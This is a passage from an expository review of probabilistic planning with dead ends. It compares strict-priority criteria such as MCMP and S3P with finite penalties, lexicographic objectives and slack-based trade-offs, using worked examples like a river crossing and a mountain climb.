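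Under an average limit, the earlier argument that the planner gives up only at dead ends no longer holds, because the budget may not allow the planner to send the abandoned flow on to the goal. In the example, the runs that fail could have reached the goal, but the planner abandons them to save tires. The best policy may also have to randomize, as it does here when deciding which runs in the second group to finish.

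### Leaving out actions that will not be used

Some of the recent speedups come from work on a different criterion. Schmalz and Trevizan minimize expected cost with a fixed penalty for failure. They set the penalty to 500 in their experiments, except in a domain based on a modular printer, where single actions have such high costs that they raised it to 10 million.

They started from the other linear program, in which the variables are the values V(s). It maximizes the value of the starting state, with one constraint for each action:

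V(s) ≤ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′).

Only the constraints for the best actions hold with equality at the solution, and the rest don't affect the answer. Ordinary heuristic search still evaluates every available action each time it updates a state. The new algorithm, CG-iLAO*, is a version of the established iLAO* that uses constraint generation. When it first explores a state, it adds only the actions that look best at that point, and it adds others if it finds that the current values violate their constraints.

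The algorithm keeps a list of the constraints that could have become violated since the last check, because checking every missing action in every round would undo the benefit of leaving actions out. If V(s) has risen, a missing action in s might now be better than those already included. If V(s) has fallen, actions that lead to s might now be more attractive. If V(s) hasn't changed, it adds no constraints to the list.

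Schmalz and Trevizan ran each planner 50 times on each of 26 problems, with a 30-minute limit per run. With the best of the three cost estimates they tried, CG-iLAO* finished all 1,300 runs, compared with 1,202 for LRTDP and 1,200 for iLAO*. It was up to eight times as fast as LRTDP and three times as fast as iLAO*, although it was about 10% slower on a few problems. It considered 43% to 65% of the actions that iLAO* did. The advantage grew as the cost estimates became more accurate, because a good estimate shows early that an action isn't worth adding.

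These results don't directly measure progress on the two-stage rule. A large enough penalty gives the same policies as MCMP, but a penalty of 500 may be too small when policies differ only slightly in goal probability.

Schmalz and Trevizan note that their approach is also compatible with S3P. That is clearly true of the second stage, which is an ordinary SSP after reweighting. The first stage is harder, because CG-iLAO* assumes that every action has a positive cost, and there are no costs when the planner is maximizing goal probability. The planner would need something like FRET to handle traps, or it could take the maximum probabilities from a flow program.

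### Learning without a model

All these methods require the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know them and has to learn from experience. If it enters a dead end, it can't learn anything more about reaching the goal until someone returns it to the start.

Early theoretical work handled this with a finite penalty. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mostly assumes that the goal is reachable from every state. An appendix relaxes this assumption by capping the cost of each state at a fixed amount, as Kolobov and colleagues had done, and by letting the agent reset when it is stuck. It mentions maximizing goal probability while keeping costs low only as a related problem.

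De Mari Pereira and de Barros (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, introduced two algorithms for such problems, one of which is Finite-Penalty Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the expected cost of each action in each state, and after every step it adjusts the estimate toward the cost just incurred plus the estimated cost from the next state. Without discounting, the estimates for a dead end would grow forever, so this version uses a finite penalty. It therefore minimizes expected cost including the penalty, and the size of the penalty is still difficult to choose.

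The other algorithm, Dual Dyna-Q, also learns a model of the environment and plans with it. The word "dual" suggests that it plans with flows, as i-dual does. A flow program can either minimize cost with a fixed penalty or apply MCMP, so planning with flows would not by itself make Dual Dyna-Q a two-stage method.

De Mari Pereira and de Barros tested the algorithms on grid navigation and standard planning problems, measuring how reliably the agent reached the goal and at what cost. In environments with dead ends, both algorithms did significantly better than discounted learning and standard model-free methods. This is good evidence against relying on discounting, but reaching the goal reliably at low cost is a weaker result than finding the lowest-cost policy among those with exactly the maximum probability of reaching it.

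A learner would have trouble applying the two-stage rule literally, because it has only estimates of the success probabilities. Suppose the road and the helicopter both succeed with probability 0.99. After a thousand trips by each, the learner might have seen 991 successes by helicopter and 989 by road. The rule would then select the helicopter, at a cost of 500 instead of 3, because of a chance difference of two successes. More data brings the estimates closer together but doesn't make them equal, so the second stage would rarely have a tie to break.

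The agent could treat two probabilities as tied if they are close enough, but it would sometimes overlook a real difference. It would need about 8 million trips by each route to distinguish a success rate of 0.99 from one of 0.9901 with reasonable confidence. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for ties by having the agent minimize cost subject to a required minimum probability of success.

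## The objection that a tiny gain can justify any cost

The two-stage rule sets no limit on the cost a planner may incur for a slightly better chance of success. Freire and Delgado (2017) made this a general objection in *GUBS*, arguing that a planner should accept a small increase in the risk of failure if doing so greatly reduces cost, which strict priority never allows.

### The river problem

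In one example, a person wants to cross a river that has a waterfall downstream. The person can walk to a bridge 10,000 meters upstream and cross safely, or walk a shorter distance and swim. Walking has a cost of 1 per meter. Each attempt to swim forward succeeds 80% of the time, and otherwise the current carries the swimmer one position closer to the waterfall. Starting farther upstream leaves more room to drift, so the risk of drowning falls with every meter walked. But only the bridge has a success probability of exactly 1, so strict priority for safety always selects the bridge.

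Told this way, the story is not a strong objection, because many people would walk for two hours to avoid a noticeable chance of drowning. The objection's strength depends on how small that chance is, and Freire and Delgado's test version of the problem has enough detail to calculate it.

The test version is a grid with 5 columns and 100 rows. The outer columns are the river banks, and the waterfall is in row 1. The person starts on one bank in row 2 and has to reach row 1 on the other bank. The bridge is in row 100, and every step costs 1. Going by the bridge takes 98 steps up, 4 across and 99 down, for a total cost of 201. In the water, the current carries the swimmer down a row with a fixed probability at each step. Freire and Delgado tried three values, the lowest being 0.4.

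Suppose the person walks up to row y and swims straight across. The average cost is 2y + 1. The swimmer drowns if the current carries them down y − 1 rows before they have made three successful strokes, which is the same as making at most two successful strokes in n = y + 1 attempts. With the weakest current, the probability of this is

0.4ⁿ · [1 + 1.5n + 1.125n(n − 1)].

| Route | Average cost | Chance of drowning | Extra cost of the bridge | Extra cost per drowning avoided |
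|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swim from row 10 | 21 | 6 in 1,000 | 180 | 30,000 |
| Swim from row 20 | 41 | 2 in 1 million | 160 | 72 million |
| Swim from row 30 | 61 | 1 in 2 billion | 140 | 280 billion |
| Bridge | 201 | 0 | | |

Strict priority selects the bridge however weak the current is. With a penalty of 10,000 for drowning, the best of these plans would be to swim from row 14, which has an average cost of 29 and a drowning risk of about 3 in 10,000. That may be too much risk to take with a person's life. But walking another 140 steps to avoid a risk of one in two billion is hard to defend, and people accept larger risks whenever they go for a walk.

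### The unbounded-cost theorem

Freire and Delgado proved that the river example generalizes. For any cost L, however large, and any probability δ, however small, there is a problem in which strict priority ranks one policy above another even though it costs over L more and raises the goal probability by less than δ.

The proof needs only one decision between two actions. The first costs more than L + 1 and always reaches the goal. The second costs 1 and reaches the goal with a probability between 1 − δ and 1, and otherwise leads to a dead end. Strict priority selects the first action. It does so even if L is a billion and δ is a billionth, because the rule never compares the two.

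One of the two actions in this proof is certain to succeed, but the objection doesn't depend on that. Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta*, a master's dissertation that Delgado supervised, gives a version in which the safest action succeeds with any probability P at a very high cost, and another action succeeds with probability P − δ at a much lower cost. MaxProb, S3P and MCMP all still choose the safest action, because they rule out the cheaper one whatever its cost. MCMP changed which costs count, but it still uses them only to choose among the safest options. The objection remains relevant, since Grover and colleagues still gave iSSPUDE and MCMP in 2026 as examples of how to handle problems where success is uncertain.

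Crispino adds everyday cases. A traveler who wants to maximize the chance of catching a flight might leave for the airport days early, in case of a traffic jam or breakdown. A student who believes that more study always improves the chance of passing an exam might study in every free hour. An engineer might spend all the available time on preventive maintenance for one aircraft.

These plans look absurd partly because the models leave things out. The student presumably also wants to sleep and see friends, and the airline wants the aircraft to fly. With a finite penalty, a modeler can represent these aims as costs, and they will have some influence on which policy is chosen. Under strict priority, costs matter only when policies are equally likely to reach the goal, so the choice of policy depends heavily on what the modeler includes in the goal.

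### The implied price of a success

Freire and Delgado also give a case with less extreme numbers. One policy reaches the goal with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another reaches it with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. Strict priority selects the first. Dividing the extra cost by the extra probability gives an implied price of

(1,000 − 1) / (0.90 − 0.89) = 99,900

per unit of probability. If each policy costs the same whether it succeeds or fails, this is the cost of one additional success. Over 100 runs, the safer policy succeeds once more on average and costs 99,900 more in total. It is also the crossover penalty, above which a finite-penalty planner would make the same choice.

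Whether 99,900 is too much depends on the goal. If costs are in dollars, many people would consider it a bargain for a success that saves someone's life, but it is an absurd amount for getting a parcel delivered on time. Strict priority leads to the same choice in both cases, and would do so even if the cost were 99.9 billion.

Within one finite problem, the extra cost accepted per unit of probability gained has an upper limit, because there are finitely many crossover penalties. Freire and Delgado prove that a safer policy is always preferred once the penalty exceeds its cost divided by its advantage in probability. In their example, this threshold is 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000, which is slightly higher than necessary because the bound ignores the other policy's cost.

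Even in a small problem, strict priority can imply a higher penalty for failure than anyone would knowingly set. In the river grid, swimming from row 99 has an average cost of 199 and a drowning probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The bridge costs 2 more, so choosing it implies a penalty of about 10³⁶ for drowning. The theorem allows L/δ to be arbitrarily large, so the implied penalty has no upper limit across all problems, and no fixed penalty is equivalent to strict priority in all of them.

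Experiments have shown much smaller increases in cost. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, changed the river problem by adding a 1% chance of falling in at each step along the bank, so that no route was completely safe. They compared a strict-priority rule, which breaks ties slightly differently, with their own criterion, GUBS, which trades cost against probability.

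| River | Strict priority | Trade-off (GUBS) | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rows | 0.921 at a cost of 47.8 | 0.917 at a cost of 38.7 | about 2,300 |
| 100 rows | 0.961 at a cost of 94.0 | 0.959 at a cost of 61.6 | about 16,000 |

These figures for extra steps per additional success are approximate, because the costs are averages over successful runs and the probabilities are rounded. The second could be anywhere from 11,000 to 32,000. Still, the figure rises sharply when the safest route gets longer. Freire and colleagues describe the differences as giving up a small amount of probability for a significant decrease in cost. But if failing means going over a waterfall, 16,000 steps per life saved is not excessive, and strict priority arguably gives the better answer on both rivers. It would give the worse answer if the swimmer were a cheap robot.

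### Can anyone set the price in advance?

A defender of strict priority can reply that the alternative requires a penalty for failure, which nobody can set without knowing the domain. The developer of a general-purpose planner doesn't know whether it will be used to deliver parcels or shut down reactors, and no single penalty suits every problem.

Crispino shows how badly a fixed penalty can fail. Suppose the planner can give up at any time for a penalty of 500. The only action that can reach the goal costs 600 and succeeds with probability 0.9, while another action costs 1 and leads straight to a dead end. The option to give up caps the cost of both at 500, so the planner ranks a 90% chance of success equal to certain failure. This is reasonable if the goal is worth only 500, because trying to reach it costs 600. But if 500 was a default chosen for a different problem, the planner may abandon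 a goal worth millions.

This is a good argument against default penalties but a weak one for strict priority, which also fixes the penalty for failure without regard to the domain. Its infinite penalty suits the reactor but not the parcel. Someone who knows which of the two the planner is for can usually choose a better penalty than infinity, even if only a rough one.

Another reply is to add a hard limit on cost, which the linear programs of Trevizan and colleagues allow. In the river grid, limiting the average cost to 150 would rule out always taking the bridge. However, the planner would still go about as far upstream as the limit allowed, to around row 74, where the chance of drowning is far below one in a trillion trillion. Swimming from row 30 would cost less than half as much, with a risk of one in two billion. A cost limit thus prevents ruinous costs, but the planner can still accept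 a large increase in cost for a tiny gain in safety, and someone has to choose the limit.

### Breaking the continuity axiom

The objection can also be stated in terms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The theory assigns a number to each outcome and ranks options by their average. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences can be represented this way exactly when they satisfy four axioms, which Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) set out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*:

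- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

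Strict priority breaks the last one. Consider three outcomes for a delivery robot:

- A: it reaches the clinic at a cost of 1.
- B: it reaches the clinic at a cost of 100.
- C: it never reaches the clinic.

A is better than B, which is better than C. Suppose a gamble gives A with probability α and C otherwise. If α is 1, the gamble is the same as A, so it is better than B. If α is less than 1, even 0.999999999, the gamble has a lower goal probability than B, so strict priority ranks it below B. No value of α makes the gamble and B equally good.

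With a penalty of 10,000 for failure, such a value exists. The gamble's expected cost is α + 10,000(1 − α), which equals 100 when α is about 0.99. A planner with that penalty would accept a failure risk of up to about 1% to save 99.

Strict priority satisfies the other three axioms. For S3P, this follows from scoring each success at cost c as the pair (1, −c) and each failure as (0, 0), then averaging the pairs over all of a policy's runs. The policy with the higher first average ranks higher, and the second average only breaks ties. The first average is the goal probability, and the second ranks policies with equal goal probability in the same order as conditional cost. For MCMP, a failure that costs f before the dead end scores (0, −f) instead.

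Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfy the first three axioms exactly when averages of such ordered lists can represent them. If continuity also holds, one number is enough. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences of decisions and mention reaching a goal first and minimizing time second as a common practical example. The rule therefore never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and anyone who calls it irrational has to argue that rational preferences must satisfy continuity.

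### Are some failures beyond price?

Continuity implies that no outcome is so bad that a person should refuse to risk it for a slight improvement, if the probability is low enough. The philosopher Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, notes that many people doubt this when the bad outcome is their own death. The usual answer is that they take such risks all the time, for instance by going back across a street to pick up a £5 note. But taking these risks does not show that refusing them would be irrational, and people may not have thought of the danger. So it may be permissible to refuse any added risk of some failures, whatever the gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a rule that breaks continuity in the same way, which is to maximize the chance of avoiding human extinction.

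Stefánsson also shows how much a person has to give up to hold this view. Suppose all outcomes are ranked from worst to best, with only small steps between neighbors. A person might accept continuity for any three neighboring outcomes, and also accept that slightly better odds can make up for a slightly worse bad outcome. Repeatedly replacing the bad outcome with the next worse one eventually reaches the worst outcome. If the person's preferences are transitive, they must then accept some small risk of catastrophe for the smallest possible improvement. They can avoid this conclusion and keep transitivity by drawing a line between catastrophes and everything else, and refusing trades across it.

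Strict priority puts any reduction in the probability of failure ahead of cost, however the modeler has defined failure. This is plausible if failure is a reactor meltdown, but much less so if it is a robot reaching a clinic after noon. Arriving at 12:01 is hardly worse than arriving at 11:59, yet the planner would accept any added cost to make a late arrival less likely.

Strict priority is open to objection even where the line is in the right place. Stefánsson finds "too extreme" the view that no improvement, however large, could justify any risk of catastrophe. Strict priority implies a version of that view, because it allows no saving, however large, to justify any avoidable loss of goal probability.

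Putting safety strictly before cost can also save fewer lives when money is limited. Suppose a mountain rescue service has a budget of $1 million. Spending it all on one mission would raise the chance of saving one climber from 0.9 to 0.9001. Dividing it among ten other missions would raise the chance of saving a climber by 0.1 in each, which would save one more life on average. A planner that applies the rule to the first mission alone would spend the whole budget there. Even someone who cares only about saving lives should object to this. Perhaps no amount of comfort makes up for a death, but the service still needs to know how much to spend on preventing each one.

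### Fragile ties

Cost matters only when probabilities tie exactly, so a tiny error in a probability can change the choice. When the road and the helicopter both reach the clinic with probability 0.99, at costs of 3 and 500, strict priority selects the road. If the model instead gives the road a probability of 0.989999, which is too low by one in a million, the rule selects the helicopter.

With a penalty of 10,000, the same error would add only 0.01 to the road's expected cost, and the road would still be cheaper by nearly 497. In general, an error of e in a goal probability changes the expected cost by e times the penalty, so it can change the choice only if the two options were already that close in expected cost. Under strict priority, the same error can change the choice however far apart their costs are.

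The road and the helicopter may tie only because someone rounded both success rates to two decimal places, since two different vehicles are unlikely to have exactly the same rate. With four decimal places, the rates would probably have differed, and cost would have played no part in the decision.

Some ties in success probability are more robust. Two roads that avoid every hazard both succeed with probability 1, whatever the probabilities of the hazards elsewhere. Plans that take the same risks in a different order also stay tied if the probabilities of those risks change. Ties between options that carry different risks are fragile, and they include many of the choices where cost matters most.

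Rounding error causes a similar problem. In each state, the strict-priority algorithm of Freire and colleagues keeps only the actions with the highest computed probability of reaching the goal. If two actions have the same true probability but their computed values differ in the last digit, the algorithm may discard the cheaper one. Before it stops, it checks that every discarded action has a lower computed probability than the best. This catches actions discarded before the values had converged, but not actions that only appear worse because of rounding.

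A planner can instead treat probabilities as tied when they are close enough, but it can then choose a cheaper policy that is slightly less safe. In the river grid with the weakest current, a person who swims from row 21 drowns slightly less than once in a million attempts. A planner with a tolerance of one in a million would count this as tied with the bridge and choose to swim, because swimming costs 43 instead of 201. Most people would probably prefer that plan. But whether the planner accepts a risk of death would then depend on a numerical setting that the programmer may have chosen only to make the software stop.

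Making the tolerance smaller does not fully solve this, because computers normally store numbers to about 16 significant digits. Above row 50 or so, the probability of swimming across safely is too close to 1 for the computer to tell the two apart. A program that uses this precision therefore can't reliably find the policy that the exact rule requires, even in this small grid.

### Stay home or climb

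So far the cost of safety has been steps, money or time. The objection is more serious when a policy that raises the goal probability also causes harm. Suppose a climber has two options:

- Stay home. This is harmless, but the probability of reaching the summit is 0.
- Climb. The climber reaches the summit with probability 0.01 and dies with probability 0.99.

S3P and MCMP both select the climb because its probability of reaching the summit, 0.01, is greater than 0. They would still select it if that probability were one in a million and every failed attempt were fatal.

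One of two reasons for this is that, in the model, every outcome other than reaching the summit is equally bad. Staying home for good and dying are both dead ends under the definition Kolobov and colleagues use.

A single finite penalty has the same fault. Let the climb cost 50 and the penalty for not reaching the summit be D. Staying home costs D, and climbing costs 50 + 0.99D, so the planner chooses the climb whenever D is above 5,000. A modeler who wants the planner to avoid death might raise D to 10 million. But this increases the climb's advantage to 99,950, because staying home incurs the same penalty as dying.

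Separate penalties for missing the summit and for dying fix this. If missing the summit carries a penalty of 1,000 and dying adds another 10 million, staying home has an expected cost of 1,000 and climbing has one of about 9.9 million, so a planner that minimizes expected cost stays home.

The other reason is strict priority, which separate penalties do not change. If the modeler adds the 10 million for dying to the costs in MCMP, the expected cost of the climb rises to about 9.9 million, but the planner still chooses the climb because it has the higher goal probability and cost only breaks ties. S3P would not count the 10 million, since no successful run includes a death. Under both criteria, the policy therefore stays the same even if the modeler foresees the harm and gives it an enormous cost.

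A defender of both criteria could say that they are meant for deciding how to pursue a goal, not whether to pursue it. On this view, someone has already decided to climb, so the model should not include staying home. But the same choice can come up during the climb. If a storm arrives when the climber is at high camp, turning back has a goal probability of 0, and going on may have a goal probability of 0.01. Both criteria then select going on, which the person who approved the climb in good weather may not have meant to approve.

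A hard limit is more useful here than it was for the river. The modeler can count each death as 1, separately from the other costs, so that the expected total is the probability of dying. With a limit of 0.001 on that total, the planner can't choose the climb with certainty. But if it can randomize, it will choose the climb about once in a thousand times, because that gives the highest goal probability the limit allows. To keep the climber at home every time, the modeler would have to set the limit to 0, which would also rule out a climb with a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

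## Ranking partial progress and harm as separate aims, 2015 to 2023

Under S3P and MCMP, a run either reaches the goal or fails, so a climber who turns back ranks no higher than one who dies. Adding levels to the ranking makes it possible to distinguish between such failures. Between 2015 and 2023, researchers added levels to reward partly finished tasks and to make avoiding harm a separate aim.

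### A level for partial progress

Suppose a robot has to check three offices for security and finds the first door closed. The whole task is now impossible, so the robot is in a dead end. S3P ignores whatever the robot does next, and MCMP counts nothing after the dead end, so neither gives the robot a reason to check the other two offices.

In 2015, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, ranked three aims in this order:

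1. Maximize the probability of completing the whole task.
2. Maximize the expected progress toward completing it.
3. Minimize the expected cost, counted until no further progress is possible.

The third aim includes the cost of failed runs, as MCMP did two years later. But it keeps adding cost after the robot meets a closed door, as long as the robot can still check other offices.

The order of the aims matters because they conflict. A planner that only minimizes cost can end up making the task impossible as soon as possible, because cost then stops accumulating. If it only maximizes progress, it can choose a plan that gets close to finishing but cannot finish.

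### Measuring progress

The designer writes the task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for conditions on the order of events, such as "visit rooms 1, 6 and 18, and stay away from the fire exit until then". A task is "co-safe" if a run can complete it in a finite number of steps. A program turns the formula into an automaton whose state records what remains to be done. The planner then works with pairs made up of a state of the world and a state of the automaton.

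Progress is a reduction in the distance d to the finished checklist. In a longer journal version of the work, Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, define this distance as

d(q) = min over next states q′ of [ d(q′) + log₂(2ᵏ / n(q, q′)) ],

with d = 0 when the task is complete. Here k is the number of basic facts in the formula, such as "the robot is in room 1", and n(q, q′) is how many of the 2ᵏ combinations of true and false facts move the checklist from q to q′. A step that few combinations can trigger counts as difficult.

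The three-room task has four facts, one for each room and one for the fire exit, so there are 16 combinations. With one room left, 8 of them complete the task, so the distance is log₂(16/8) = 1. With two rooms left, 4 of them do, and the distance is 2. With three left, the distance is 3, so finishing each room reduces it by 1.

This calculation uses the checklist and not the map, so it lets the robot be in several rooms at once. Lacerda and colleagues left out the map deliberately, because on the map a robot that needs to get through a closed door is infinitely far from completing its task, however many other rooms it checks. Steps that the checklist can reverse don't count as progress, so the robot can't keep adding to its progress by going in circles.

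The 2015 version used 1/n(q, q′) in place of the logarithm, which gives distances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 with three, two and one rooms left. This change can alter the planner's choice, although the 2019 paper treats it as harmless because it keeps the states in the same order. The planner maximizes expected progress, which depends on the size of each step as well as the order. Suppose one room is locked, and the robot can either check one of the other two for certain or take a gamble with a 0.6 probability of checking both and a 0.4 probability of checking neither. Under the 2015 measure, expected progress is 0.25 for the certain room and 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225 for the gamble, so the robot checks the certain room. Under the 2019 measure, the values are 1 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it takes the gamble.

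The middle level therefore involves trade-offs, at rates set by the formula rather than by anyone's view of what each room is worth. An alternative, weighted skipping, lets the designer set a penalty for each missed part of a task, but the planner must then evaluate every combination of skipped parts. In the 2019 tests, weighted skipping ran out of memory on an eight-room building, while the three-level method handled ten rooms.

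### Nested value iteration

The first implementation solved the three problems in sequence, using each answer as a constraint on the next problem. This took about nine minutes for a model with roughly 21,000 states. Later in 2015, Lacerda, Parker and Hawes reduced the time to about 10 seconds in *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*.

Their algorithm keeps three tables, for the probability of completion, the expected further progress and the expected further cost. It goes through the actions in each state and computes all three numbers for each action. An action replaces the current choice if it has

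- a higher probability of completion, or
- the same probability and more progress, or
- the same probability and progress, and a lower cost.

The algorithm repeats this until all three tables stop changing. It tests for exact equality at two levels, so a rounding error can now break a tie at either one.

### Three rooms and a fire exit

In the 2019 example, a robot has to visit three of the six rooms in an office without first entering the spot in front of a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9. The direct route has a 0.2 chance of leading the robot into that spot, so it takes a detour. It completes the task with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, compared with about 0.58 by the direct route. The expected time for the detour is 17.27 seconds overall, 18.27 when the robot succeeds and 14.58 when it fails. Failed runs are shorter because the robot has fewer rooms to enter.

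A planner that only maximizes the probability of completion also takes the detour, but its robot stops at the first closed door. The door probabilities determine how much this matters:

| | Stops at the first closed door | Three-level ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of checking all three rooms | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Average rooms checked, all runs | 2.44 | 2.70 |
| Average rooms checked, failed runs | 0.93 | 1.89 |

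The middle level doubles what the robot achieves when it fails, without lowering its chance of success.

The three-level ranking can also change what the robot does before it fails. If one door is closed more often than the others, MCMP favors trying that door first, because if it is closed, the robot learns early that it can't finish the job. Under the three-level ranking, the robot will check every open room anyway, so finding the closed door early saves much less.

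However, progress only breaks ties between plans that are equally likely to complete the task. Suppose one plan always checks two rooms but can never reach the third, while another checks all three with probability 0.01 and none otherwise. The ranking selects the second plan, although it checks 0.03 rooms on average instead of 2. Lacerda and colleagues note that a designer can put progress first instead. A plan that checks all three rooms with probability 0.6 and none otherwise would then lose to the plan that always checks two, because it checks only 1.8 on average.

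The method is fast enough for real robots. Planning took less than 7 seconds for a delivery task at a site of more than 2,000 square meters, where people had to hold four of the doors open.

### Separate aims for things to avoid

The three-level ranking does not rank harm separately. Entering the fire exit counts against the robot only because it ruins the rest of the task. Once the robot has checked every open room, it has no more progress to lose, so the ranking gives it no reason to keep the exit clear.

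Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives*, let the designer rank harms explicitly. Each aim is either to reach a certain set of states or to avoid one forever, and the model has no costs. The planner compares policies by their probability of achieving each aim, in order of priority.

Their model is a stochastic game, which is an MDP with an opponent who chooses the actions in some states. The opponent can represent, for instance, other drivers whose behavior has no known probabilities. The planner looks for the best list it can guarantee against any opponent.

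Loops cause trouble when an aim to avoid something ranks below an aim to reach something. In one of the paper's examples, the best achievable list is (1/2, 1/4), meaning a 1/2 chance of reaching the target and a 1/4 chance of avoiding the forbidden states. The player can also step back and try again later without changing either chance. But a player who steps back forever gets (0, 1), always avoiding the forbidden states but never reaching the target. GPCI eliminated such loops by giving every step a cost, but here steps have no cost. Chatterjee and colleagues instead make the player continue until it has reached a target or can no longer reach any. They weight the chance of this first happening at each state by the chance of staying safe from there on, and the player maximizes the total.

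### Memory and complexity

When a player has several aims, the best action can depend on which ones the player has already achieved. For example, a climber who wants to reach the summit and then a hut in the valley should go up on the first visit to high camp and down on the second. The player may even do best to achieve a less important aim first, if the opponent could trap the player at the more important target.

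Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the player needs to remember only which aims the run has already achieved or violated, and never needs to randomize. For n aims, 2ⁿ − 1 memory settings are enough, and some games require that many. If every target and every forbidden state ends the run, the player needs no memory.

They also studied how hard it is to decide whether a player can guarantee a given list of probabilities. If the number of aims is fixed, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, so either answer has a short proof. That was also the best bound known in 2020 for a single aim. If the number of aims can grow, the problem is PSPACE-hard, even without an opponent. The paper's best upper bound for this case is NEXPTIME ∩ coNEXPTIME, where proofs can be exponentially long. The gap between the two bounds remained open.

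A strict ranking makes these games simpler. Without one, a deterministic strategy may need infinite memory, and it can matter which player commits to a strategy first. In *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues had modeled a self-driving car with several unranked aims. Their method computes the available trade-offs, and a designer chooses among them. For example, the car might have a 0.9 probability of arriving without an accident on roads of quality 4, or a 0.8 probability on roads of quality 5.

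### How much choice the first aim leaves

Chatterjee and colleagues tested their algorithm on four kinds of game, including the car. The table gives the largest version of each. The last column shows the average number of actions per state before and after the algorithm removes actions that are not optimal for the first aim.

| Game | Aims, most important first | States | Seconds | Actions per state |
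|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | Win; draw | 96,295 | 3 | 1.48, then 1.48 |
| Car | Avoid an accident; reach the destination | 502 | under 1 | 1.56, then 1.07 |
| Robot in a burning building | Save a person; avoid damage to the robot | 400,000 | 548 | 2.52, then 1.01 |
| Intruder | Avoid an observer; get out; find a valuable item | 1,436,404 | 281 | 2.13, then 1.51 |

The algorithm took at most about 1.7 times as long as solving for each aim separately. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of aims, but in the extended version, *Stochastic games with lexicographic objectives* (2023), Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues say they know of no natural example with many more than three.

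The experiments measured speed, not how much of the second aim the player gave up for the first, but the last column gives some indication of this. An average of 1 means that no choices remain, so in the burning building the first aim decides almost everything. The car also has little choice left once the algorithm has minimized the risk of an accident. A lower-ranked aim may therefore have very little influence, even when the designer cares about it a great deal.

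### The objection in reverse

Ranking "avoid death" above "reach the summit" keeps the climber at home when the climb is almost certainly fatal, which S3P and MCMP fail to do. But it also keeps the climber at home when the climb is almost perfectly safe:

| Climb | Chance of death | Chance of reaching the summit | Choice with summit first | Choice with survival first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hopeless | 0.99 | 0.01 | Climb | Stay home |
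| Nearly safe | 1 in a billion | 0.99 | Climb | Stay home |

Most climbers would stay home in the first case and go in the second. Neither order gives both answers, and adding more levels doesn't help, because the first level already determines the choice.

The planner is now too cautious. It gives up nearly certain success to avoid a tiny risk of death, whereas before it accepted any risk of death for a slightly better chance of success. In the second row, it gives up about 990 million successful climbs for each death it prevents, and a smaller risk would make that number larger.

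Ranking safety above reaching the goal can cause more harm than it prevents when the goal itself protects people. Suppose a robot carries urgent medicine to a clinic. It kills a pedestrian on one trip in a million, and the medicine saves a patient on one trip in a thousand. If avoiding collisions comes first, the robot never leaves the depot. Over a million missed trips, this prevents one pedestrian's death and causes the deaths of 1,000 patients. The designer can fix this case by giving patients' and pedestrians' deaths the same priority, so that the planner can add them up. Harms of different kinds, such as injuries and deaths, are harder to combine because the designer has to decide how many injuries equal one death.

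Ranking harm first works well when some policy avoids the harm completely and still does the job. Many policies may then tie at zero risk, and the planner chooses between them by how well they achieve the goal. But this depends on the model containing exact zeros. A robot carrying medicine along an empty road will deliver it if the modeler leaves out a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting someone, but will stay in the depot if a more careful modeler includes that chance. Likewise, a self-driving car that ranks avoiding accidents first will never set out if it can stay parked at no risk.

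Separate finite penalties for missing the summit and for dying rule out the nearly hopeless climb but allow the nearly safe one. With the same figures as before, the nearly safe climb has an expected cost of about 60, compared with 1,000 for staying home. But someone has to choose the penalties, or else decide how much slack to allow on the first aim before the second one counts.

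## Accepting less than the maximum probability, 2015 to 2026

From 2015 onward, researchers proposed rules that let a planner accept less than the maximum goal probability, while limiting how much it can give up. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, argue against strict priority with the example of a traveler who can raise the chance of arriving from 95% to 96% only by tripling the length of the journey. Strict priority requires the longer journey, but most people would settle for 95%.

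### Slack on the first aim

The earliest of these rules, from *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015), keeps the ranking but gives each aim a slack δ, the most its value may fall below the optimum to benefit lower-ranked aims. A slack of 0 gives strict priority. The order and the slack can also depend on the situation. In the paper's example, a car can drive itself only on some roads. If the driver is tired, the planner puts self-driving roads first with no slack. Otherwise it puts travel time first, perhaps with some slack so that it can include more self-driving roads.

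The planner applies the slack one action at a time. In each state it keeps every action whose value for the first aim is within

η = (1 − γ)δ

of the best, where γ is the discount factor, and then optimizes the second aim over the actions it kept. In the worst case the agent loses η at every step. With discounting, these losses add up to η + γη + γ²η + …, or η / (1 − γ), which is exactly δ.

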